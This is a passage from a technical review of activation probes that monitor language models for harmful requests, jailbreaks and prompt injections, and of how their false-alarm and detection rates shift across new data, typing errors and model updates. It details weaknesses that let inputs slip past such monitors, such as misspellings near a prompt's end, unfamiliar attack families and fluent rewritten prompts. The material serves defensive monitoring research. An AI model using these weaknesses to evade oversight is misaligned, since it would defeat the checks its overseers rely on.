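The overall rate was close to its target because higher and lower rates from different sources averaged out. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be much lower, but the difference between deployment data and ordinary coding is clear. The low rate on SWE-chat is encouraging because some of its sessions run to a million tokens, and longer sessions give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

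Detection became less accurate as more text preceded a passage. Only 29 of the synthetic sessions used for this comparison reached 128,000 tokens. The later passages also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

A probe can recognise a harmful session without recognising which part is harmful. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe with a single label per session and a similar one on labelled passages. The session-labelled probe was slightly better at classifying whole sessions, with a partial AUROC of 0.958 against 0.947. (This measure covers only false positive rates up to 10%, and guessing scores 0.5.) But it was worse at locating harmful requests, scoring 0.641 against 0.900.

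The timing of an alarm matters because a late one may not prevent the harm. At the 5% setting, the main probe raised its first alarm during the first harmful passage in 56% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, after it in 28%, and before it in 10%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%. The probe also flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of passages in harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of these flagged passages, many seemed harmful, so labeling errors probably explain part of the difference.

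The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at this setting, while a language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The comparison is biased towards the probe, because the same labelling procedure produced its training data and the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On single requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models separated harmful from harmless ones better than the probe at low false positive rates. A team building a cascade therefore can't assume the second stage will be more accurate on every kind of input.

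### Use in production

Even a small probe slows a system down if users must wait for its scores. Alfano and colleagues found that with 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same processor as the model reduced output speed by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the speed loss to 0.6%.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal use of AI for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour. The later layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If the probes determine which cases the later layers receive, a shift in probe scores would affect all of those layers, as in a two-stage cascade.

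## Do probes recognise attacks of a kind they were not trained on?

Probes recognise some kinds of attack that were missing from their training data, but far less reliably than tests on familiar datasets suggest. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe that caught 97% of attacks from familiar datasets at a 1% false-positive rate. On new datasets it caught an average of 39%, even with a new threshold for each one. Results vary so much between datasets and models that success on one new attack is a poor predictor of success on another. Adding an instruction after the user's message can improve detection. On real traffic, Anthropic has kept false alarms rare by having a second classifier check whatever the probe flags.

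### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers who report that a probe works on unseen attacks may have tested it on new examples of a type in its training data, on a new type, or against people who adapt their attacks to the probe.

Ordinary cross-validation tests a probe only on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. In the usual five-fold version, researchers pool all their datasets, split the pool at random into five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four. Each part contains about a fifth of every dataset, so a probe tested on an AdvBench prompt has already been trained on about 400 other AdvBench prompts. A separate test set has the same weakness if it comes from the same source as the training data.

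A harder test is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test the probe on it. Even this may not involve a new type of attack. If researchers leave out AdvBench, the training data may still include HarmBench, another list of harmful requests. To test a new type, they have to leave out every dataset of that type.

### Leaving out a dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The main probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activation at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. For probes on three other models, AUROC was 8 to 17 points lower on left-out datasets than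 in cross-validation.

Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe trained on them can learn the same shortcuts as one trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. A classifier using the same activations could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. The table shows how often the Llama probe was right with and without each dataset in its training data.

| Dataset | Contents | In training | Left out |
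|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The type of attack was a poor predictor of whether the probe would catch it. The probe caught 91% of the attacks in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Detection also varied by model. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% and a probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A larger model didn't guarantee better detection, since probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught 29% or 65%, depending on the layer.

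The AUROC of 0.912 may slightly overstate the loss of ranking, because it pools scores from many separately trained probes. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks its own dataset well. In tests by David and colleagues, pooling the scores instead of averaging the AUROC within datasets lowered the figure only a little for a linear probe (from 0.814 to 0.796) but more for a small neural network (from 0.844 to 0.747).

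### Leaving out a whole type of attack

Fomin then left out all the datasets of one type at a time. For harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71% when one dataset was left out to 45% when both were. The two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, have similar activations, so training on one had helped the probe recognise the other. For jailbreaks and for prompt injections, accuracy fell by only about one point. The datasets within each of these types seem to have so little in common that training on the others barely helped the probe recognise the one left out. Detection of one set of malicious emails improved by ten points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

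Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so a designer can't delete it without losing accuracy.

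### Thresholds for unfamiliar attacks

The accuracies above use a cut-off of 0.5. The cut-off with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Part of this variation arises because attacks are more common in some datasets than in others. In BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, 95% of prompts are attacks, so flagging nearly everything gives a high F1 score. But the best cut-off was also 0.01 for Deepset, where most prompts are harmless.

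Fomin also compared the probe with two of Meta's text classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, after setting the probe's threshold to match each classifier's false-positive rate. The table gives the share of attacks caught.

| | Probe, 0.4% FPR | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% FPR | Probe, 3% FPR | Llama Guard 3, 3% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 46% | 37% | 64% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 20% | 49% | 56% | 29% |
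| Injections in emails, code or tables | 21% | 37% | 60% | 27% |
| Injections in an agent's tool output | 24% | not tested | 88% | not tested |
| Password extraction | 12% | 100% | 54% | 15% |

With the stricter threshold, the probe lost most of its detections of everything except harmful requests. The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because its threshold was set on the harmless test prompts.

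### Unfamiliar harmless prompts and typing errors

Probes can do as badly on new kinds of harmless prompt as on new kinds of attack. David and colleagues tested five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using 29 datasets. One dataset contains 2,500 harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools over several turns. When this dataset was left out of training, every probe flagged at least 97% of its conversations. Nearly all the other conversations of this form in the training data were attacks, so the probes may have learned to associate the form with attacks. On another collection of harmless tool use, the linear probe flagged 93% of prompts, while a probe with attention weights flagged less than 1%.

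Typing errors can make a probe miss attacks of a familiar kind. David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small changes per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or mistyping the final punctuation. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with a new threshold set for the misspelt prompts. The errors had therefore worsened the probe's ranking of prompts at low false-positive rates, although the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

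A typing error rotates the activation at the misspelt token by about 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect fades to less than 15% of that size within about ten tokens. A probe that uses only the last token is therefore vulnerable to errors near the end of a message. Probes that combined scores from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point, but they lost between 4 and 17 points when every second word had an error.

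David and colleagues also improved probes that use a single token by adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message. They take the activation at the end of this text, then delete the text before the model answers. After they retrained the probe at this position, detection was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on misspelt ones. Training the original probe on misspelt prompts helped less, giving 93.8%. On new datasets, however, the added text raised average detection only from 39% to 47%.

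### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested what the added text should contain. They used 13 datasets, nine of which include attacks, and held out each in turn. One version of the text asks the model to start its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another uses the meaningless labels A and B instead. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for the nine datasets with attacks.

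| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no added text | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.917 |
| AUROC, labels A and B | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| AUROC, malicious or benign | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| Caught at 1% FPR, no added text | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| Caught at 1% FPR, labels A and B | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| Caught at 1% FPR, malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

On Llama, adding a fact about the ocean or an instruction to read carefully did not improve the AUROC, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the extra text. On Gemma, any added text helped somewhat. The choice of labels made little difference to the AUROC, but only meaningful labels improved detection on Llama at a 1% false-positive rate.

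David and Fomin describe the gain as better ranking, not recalibration, so a developer still has to set a threshold for the new traffic. The averages also don't show failures on particular kinds of attack, like those on the jailbreak families described earlier. With the malicious-or-benign text, the Gemma probe had an AUROC of 0.916 on the password attacks in Mosscap but caught only 4% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. On Qwen, the same text reduced detection of these attacks from 15% to under 1%.

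### Retrained layers and separate classifiers

Most of the evidence on learned heads comes from Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes and retrained final layer were described at the start. About 4,000 of their harmful test prompts were disguised questions about dangerous biology. Some kinds of disguise had appeared in the training data and others were new. Another 2,500 prompts came from people who were paid to break the safeguards of other Claude models and didn't know about these detectors. The published scores combine familiar and new disguises. All the prompts concern biological weapons, so the test doesn't cover a new kind of harm.

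The retrained layer did better on the test than expected from its loss on familiar data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because the large model underneath helps it generalise. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

A probe applied at the end of an added question about biological harm did about as well as one that took a moving average of token scores, but the added question needed more computation.

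### False alarms on real traffic

In the production system that followed, a linear probe monitors every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like the cascades described earlier, the system sends high-scoring exchanges to a second stage, here a separate classifier, but it then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

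Anthropic tested this on real traffic in December 2025 without acting on the decisions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The whole system's false alarm rate was at most its refusal rate of 0.05%, since some of the refusals may have been correct. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1% extra computation.

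Comparing the final system with the original's published refusal rate of 0.38% exaggerates the progress. Anthropic's later implementation of the original design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Anthropic set the older design and the first intermediate system, neither of which used probes, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Both refused a smaller share of real traffic, a rare example of a threshold producing fewer refusals than intended. This fits the earlier evidence that real users' messages make a better calibration set than curated instructions.

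In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data, a probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did, and the false-alarm rate for chemists and biologists can be much higher than the average over all traffic.

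Activation-based detectors can be defeated, even after good results on a fixed set of attacks, by attackers who adapt to them. Fomin cites work in which such attackers got past twelve recent defences.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the production system. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore plausible but not firmly established. These attempts also tested the whole system, not the probe alone.

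## Does a probe still work after the model is updated?

A probe usually still works after quantisation, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, but it often ranks prompts less well after fine-tuning. The activations generally still contain the information the probe uses, and developers can recover most of the lost ranking performance without new labels. Updates are more likely to disrupt a probe's threshold than its ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured one update that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% while the AUROC barely changed.

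### The same prompts, different activations

In the shifts described so far, the prompts changed and the model stayed the same. An update does the reverse. If h(x) is the activation for prompt x before the update and h′(x) the activation afterwards, a linear probe's score becomes

w·h′(x) + b = s(x) + w·(h′(x) − h(x))

After the update, the probe's w and b are unchanged, but the activations it reads come from a different distribution. Only movement along w affects the score. As with a change of subject or style, if the activations for every prompt move by the same amount along w, only the threshold is misplaced, but if the amount varies between prompts, the ranking can also suffer.

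*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al.) argues that fine-tuning keeps a model's existing features relevant but changes their distribution. The correct labels for a harmfulness probe at least stay the same after fine-tuning, whereas those for a correctness probe can change.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained logistic probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Each probe was meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations or the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the last task "refusal-compliance", but its labels describe the request, not whether the model refuses. Each probe used the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five probes per layer on different subsamples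 of the data.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, three of them tested only on Qwen. Six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Duan trained separate adapters on general instructions, safe refusals and the removal of personal information, and tested each both as an add-on and merged into the original weights. The twelfth update used safety data to train an adapter on a quantised model, a method called QLoRA.

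| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only (GPTQ or AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations (W8A8) | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, add-on | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

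Developers design quantisation to preserve a model's outputs, which probably keeps the activations close to their old values too, whereas they fine-tune a model to change its outputs.

Some of the extra damage that Duan attributes to QLoRA may come from its training data. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, which was the main cause of degradation in the harmfulness probes, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only eight adapters, four for each model.

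How much a probe degraded depended as much on its task as on the update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 AUROC, but the median drop in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was ten percentage points.

### Has the signal disappeared or moved?

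Duan retrained probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes had therefore failed mainly because their directions no longer matched the activations. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* gives an extreme example. Training a model against a fixed probe moved activations across the probe's boundary, but harmfulness was still linearly detectable.

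In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with XSTest, then applied them to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction between the mean safe and mean unsafe activations rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

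If the two classes had equal, spherical distributions and the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% for a 30° rotation. On the DeepSeek-trained models, the angles predicted 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may be perpendicular to w, where it can't affect the score. The angle also did poorly at predicting which probes lost accuracy, so a developer needs to test the probe itself.

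These small losses are consistent with Duan's results on XSTest, where the median loss was 0.005. They don't show that a probe for personal information would still work after the same updates.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained models to predict each probe's loss before anyone tests it on the updated model. The inputs include the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and calibration, and the distance between the two classes in activation space. Duan compared these models with lookup tables of average past losses. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

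| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The improvement for a new model was smaller than 0.05, the margin Duan had set as meaningful. The improvement for new updates may come partly from near-duplicates, because when an add-on adapter is left out, its merged version, which has almost identical losses, stays in the training data.

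A developer with time to recheck only 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses by choosing probes with the predictor than by using a lookup table or choosing at random. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to check first, not to declare a probe safe to use.

### Realignment without labels

To repair a probe, the developer runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both the old and the updated model and stores the two activations for each prompt. The next step is to fit a matrix A that maps the new activations back onto the old ones:

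A h′(x) ≈ h(x)

For each new prompt, the system then multiplies the updated model's activation by A and applies the old probe. Since

w·(A h′(x)) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′(x) + b

the developer can calculate Aᵀw once and use it as the weights of a new linear probe. This adds no computation when the system is running, but fitting A requires access to the old model or its stored activations.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. AUROC returned to 0.853–0.861 for personal information (0.855 before the updates) and to 0.954–0.958 for harmful requests (0.951 before). Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so realignment depends on the correspondence between the two models.

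Duan had also prepared more demanding repairs, including training on a few labels and full retraining, but none of the 111 cases needed them. The test for success was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The test also measured only ranking. All four tasks had labels that depend on the prompt, so the results don't cover probes that predict a model's own errors.

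### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes needed repair under Duan's criteria.

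Turning the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 15%. Harmful prompts also scored higher, so detection rose from 40% to 79%. Replacing version 0.1 of the Mistral chat model with version 0.2 cut false alarms by about 95%, but detection fell from 74% to 37%.

Eight of the ten rises in the false-positive rate occurred when a base model was instruction-tuned. By contrast, four later training steps on instruction-tuned models changed the rate by less than a quarter. The prompt format also differed between the two groups of tests, so the kind of update may not be the only cause of the difference.

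Even brief fine-tuning can push a probe's false-positive rate far above its target. After 25 steps of LoRA training on safety data, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions. But the median loss of AUROC across these LoRA runs was about 0.009, far below Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim can't say whether the models, data or tasks account for the difference.

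Tsatsos saw a similar change in false alarms. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek-trained ones.

Realignment did not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two maps, one fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and one restricted to a rotation. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests after ridge regression and in 13 after the rotation. Running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and using them to set a new threshold brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine tests reported.

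### Moving a probe to a different model

Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models from four families, giving 30 combinations of source and destination. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and fitted the rotation R that minimises

Σ ‖R a_i − b_i‖²

where a_i and b_i are the centred activations for the same sentence in the source and destination models. They then rotated the probe's direction into the destination model's activation space. Their "mean-shift" probe is the mean-difference direction described at the start, and they compared it with logistic regression.

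On tasks where the label depends on the prompt, such as detecting unsafe requests, the mean-shift probe kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the destination model. On TruthfulQA it kept 86%. Transfer was weaker for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the mean-shift probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Models differ in when they change their answers, so some of the source model's labels were wrong for the destination model.

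*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead uses a probe based on the angles between a prompt's activation and those of a fixed set of example prompts. These angles have the same meaning in every model, and probes that used them deteriorated less than standard probes after quantisation and LoRA fine-tuning. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, however, rotation gave a higher AUROC than using angles, by 0.11 for logistic regression probes and 0.19 for mean-shift probes.

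Bakker and Louizos also found a case in which a probe needs retraining. A probe that predicted whether other models would solve mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, but a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79.

### Why a closer match can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun also tried five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks. All five matched the activations of held-out sentences more closely than the rotation did, with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60. But probes moved with these maps had a lower average AUROC, 0.81 to 0.85 against 0.88. Using 20,000 sentences instead of 600 did not change the ranking.

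The reason is that a map can fit most of the variation in ordinary sentences while distorting the direction a probe needs. Suppose activations vary a lot in one direction, with variance 100, and little in another, with variance 1. Even if the two models agree perfectly, ridge regression with a penalty of λ multiplies a direction of variance v by

v / (v + λ)

With λ = 10, the map multiplies the first direction by 0.91 and the second by 0.09. The average error stays small, but if harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in the second direction, the map removes most of that difference, whereas a rotation would not shrink it.

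In the experiment, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97% of the variance in the sentences, but the other three quarters contained 40% of the squared weight of a probe for difficult mathematics problems. Ridge regression shrank weights in the lowest-variance quarter about seven times as much as those in the highest-variance quarter.

### Detection at a 5% false-positive rate

To detect unsafe requests, Alpman and Altun trained probes on JailbreakBench and tested them on XSTest. They first set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from an unrelated prompt-injection dataset. With that threshold, as noted earlier, the mean-shift probe's false-alarm rate on XSTest was 27% on the model it was trained on and 31% after transfer. The choice of calibration prompts therefore caused most of the false alarms.

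They then set the threshold on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, measured false alarms on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The typical rate returned to about 5%, as expected for any score when both halves come from the same source. But with only 125 calibration prompts, about one split in twenty gave a rate above 10%. The table shows how much the probes differed in detection.

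| Probe | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-shift, trained on the destination model | 4.8% | 86.0% |
| Mean-shift, transferred | 5.0% | 81.1% |
| Logistic regression, trained on the destination model | 5.0% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression, transferred | 5.3% | 50.7% |

When the probes were transferred between models, the detection rate fell by five percentage points for the mean-shift probe and thirty for logistic regression. Logistic regression gives more weight to low-variance directions, which can help on the original model but correspond less closely between models. Tuning the penalty on large weights for accuracy on the original model made transfer worse, because it favoured a penalty that was too weak.

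Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model if the original labelled prompts are still available. On XSTest, a probe trained on the new model needed at most four labelled examples to match the transferred probe, though a probe for predicting the difficulty of mathematics problems needed 57. Transfer is mainly useful when the labelled data have been deleted or are too private to share.

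## Can a shift be detected and calibration restored?

Developers can detect many shifts without labelled examples, but the available tests also react to harmless differences, and none can detect a change in what counts as harmful. Once a developer knows about a shift, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts from the new setting restores the false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold can't improve how well the probe ranks prompts, so the detection rate may fall. Adjusting for a new base rate or a new mix of inputs needs less data, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from other kinds of classifier.

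### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test estimates whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to the scores of four classifiers that detect harmful text. If F_old(s) is the share of old scores at or below s, and F_new(s) is the same share for new scores, the statistic is

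D = the largest value of |F_new(s) − F_old(s)| over all s

In the earlier worked example, raising every harmless score by half a standard deviation gives a D of about 0.20. With 200 old and 200 new scores, chance alone produces a D above 0.14 about 5% of the time, so the test would usually detect the shift. With 50 of each, the 5% threshold is 0.27, so the test would usually miss it.

Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 800 simulated runs, the stream of prompts switched from harmless ones to a new kind, such as rephrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the switch. But most of the new prompts were harmful, so the alarms may only reflect high scores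 from a classifier that was working well. On a more varied mix of real traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor, so its threshold, like a probe's, does not transfer reliably to new data.

A test on scores misses shifts that change the activations but not the distribution of scores. To find such shifts, a developer can train a classifier to tell old activations from new ones. If it does clearly better than chance on held-out examples, the distributions differ. The maximum mean discrepancy can also detect a difference, without training a classifier, by comparing the average similarity within each set of activations with the average similarity between the two sets. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses a related nearest-neighbour test to compare the activations of a prompt with those of the model's response, in order to detect hallucinations.

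Such tests can be too sensitive to be informative. *Confidently Wrong* trained a classifier on text embeddings to separate the original attacks from three new kinds. The classifier was almost perfect each time (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00), even though the prompt-injection detectors worked well on one of the new kinds. A finer measure of distance may be more informative. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) made 192 comparisons of real users' prompts across time, user groups and regions. It found that drift over time was correlated with worse answers, but it did not measure the accuracy of a probe.

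### Measuring how unusual a prompt is

The Mahalanobis distance gives every prompt its own score, so it can pick out one strange prompt in ordinary traffic. With μ for the mean of the reference activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, the distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its standard deviation. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of three units counts as 0.3 in the first and 3 in the second.

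The method can detect new styles, languages and formats if they move the activations outside their usual range, but not a change in the proportions of familiar prompts, because each prompt's activations stay within that range. It also needs a good estimate of Σ, which has about eight million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, avoid the estimation problem by reducing each prompt to 15 numbers. JBShield is an earlier jailbreak detector, and their replacement for it runs on Llama-3-8B. It computes the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. They fitted one mean and covariance to 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca and another to 100 openly harmful prompts from HarmBench. The score is the distance to the nearer group:

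M(x) = min(d_harmless(x), d_harmful(x))

The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks. It flags prompts that resemble neither group, so an openly harmful request should pass, leaving the model to refuse it.

With a 5% target, it flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts and 3 of 100 openly harmful ones. The two rates average exactly 5% at every calibration size tested, which fits the appendix's description of setting the threshold on the test prompts themselves. These rates are therefore not evidence that the threshold would transfer.

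Derya and Sunar also tested 50 prompts from each of nine published attacks. The detector caught all the prompts from five of them, including SAA and requests in Zulu, but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request until it works. PAIR's prompts are fluent and resemble harmless ones. The Zulu result needs to be checked against harmless Zulu prompts, because the harmless test prompts all came from Alpaca and the detector might flag any unusual prompt.

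Unfamiliar inputs aren't always the ones a model gets wrong. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the distance between an input and its nearest reference examples to predict errors by language models that choose among fixed options. The AUROC was 0.54 on one model and 0.50 on another. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking knowledge questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested image classifiers and found that the best measure of distance depended on the network and the size of the shift.

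### Tracking the alarm rate

The simplest monitor counts how often the probe fires. If a share π of prompts is harmful, the alarm rate is

A = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

When harmful prompts are rare, the second term dominates. The probe in the earlier example flagged 5,085 of 100,000 prompts, 90 of them harmful. If every score rose by half a standard deviation, it would flag about 12,700, an obvious increase. If attacks became ten times as common, it would flag 5,850. If it stopped catching attacks, it would flag 4,995, a drop of only 90, and chance alone often moves the total by more than that. Extra false alarms are therefore much easier to notice from the alarm rate than missed attacks are.

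For classes that are less rare, counting predictions works better. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model predicted each label in windows of 50 inputs with that label's usual frequency. This detected 95–99% of changes in class frequency that tests on confidence and embeddings missed. For a probe with two outcomes, the same test tracks the alarm rate. But the shifts they tested made some news categories 10 or 100 times as common as others, which is much easier to detect than a rise from one attack in 1,000 prompts to one in 100.

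A moderate change in the alarm rate may only reflect a different mix of text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe for memorised text to fire on 10% of a general collection, and it fired on 3.8% of answers full of numbers and 12.7% of chat instructions. If reviewers can confirm which prompts are harmless, a developer can test the false-positive rate directly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents whose threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. About 4 of 75 new harmless cases should have exceeded it, but 14 did. Without a shift, the probability of 14 or more would be 0.17%.

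After a model update, the developer can instead run stored harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the change in the false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁):

G = [1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)]

They raised an alarm if G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table compares this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. "Damaged" means the measured false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

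| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated change in false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of alarms on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The KS test found the most damage but also flagged almost half of the undamaged probes, because it reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution. Comparing the activations directly could instead miss damage. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

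Stored prompts can't be used to detect a change in what users type, because an unchanged model computes the same activations for those prompts every time.

### When the meaning of harm changes

Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 prompts ask how to open locks, and a company decides that its model should no longer answer them. Users keep sending the same prompts, so the probe still flags 5,085 of them, including 100 (5%) of the questions about locks. But there are now 2,100 harmful prompts instead of 100, and the probe catches only 190 of them. Its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 9%, while its false-positive rate is still 5%.

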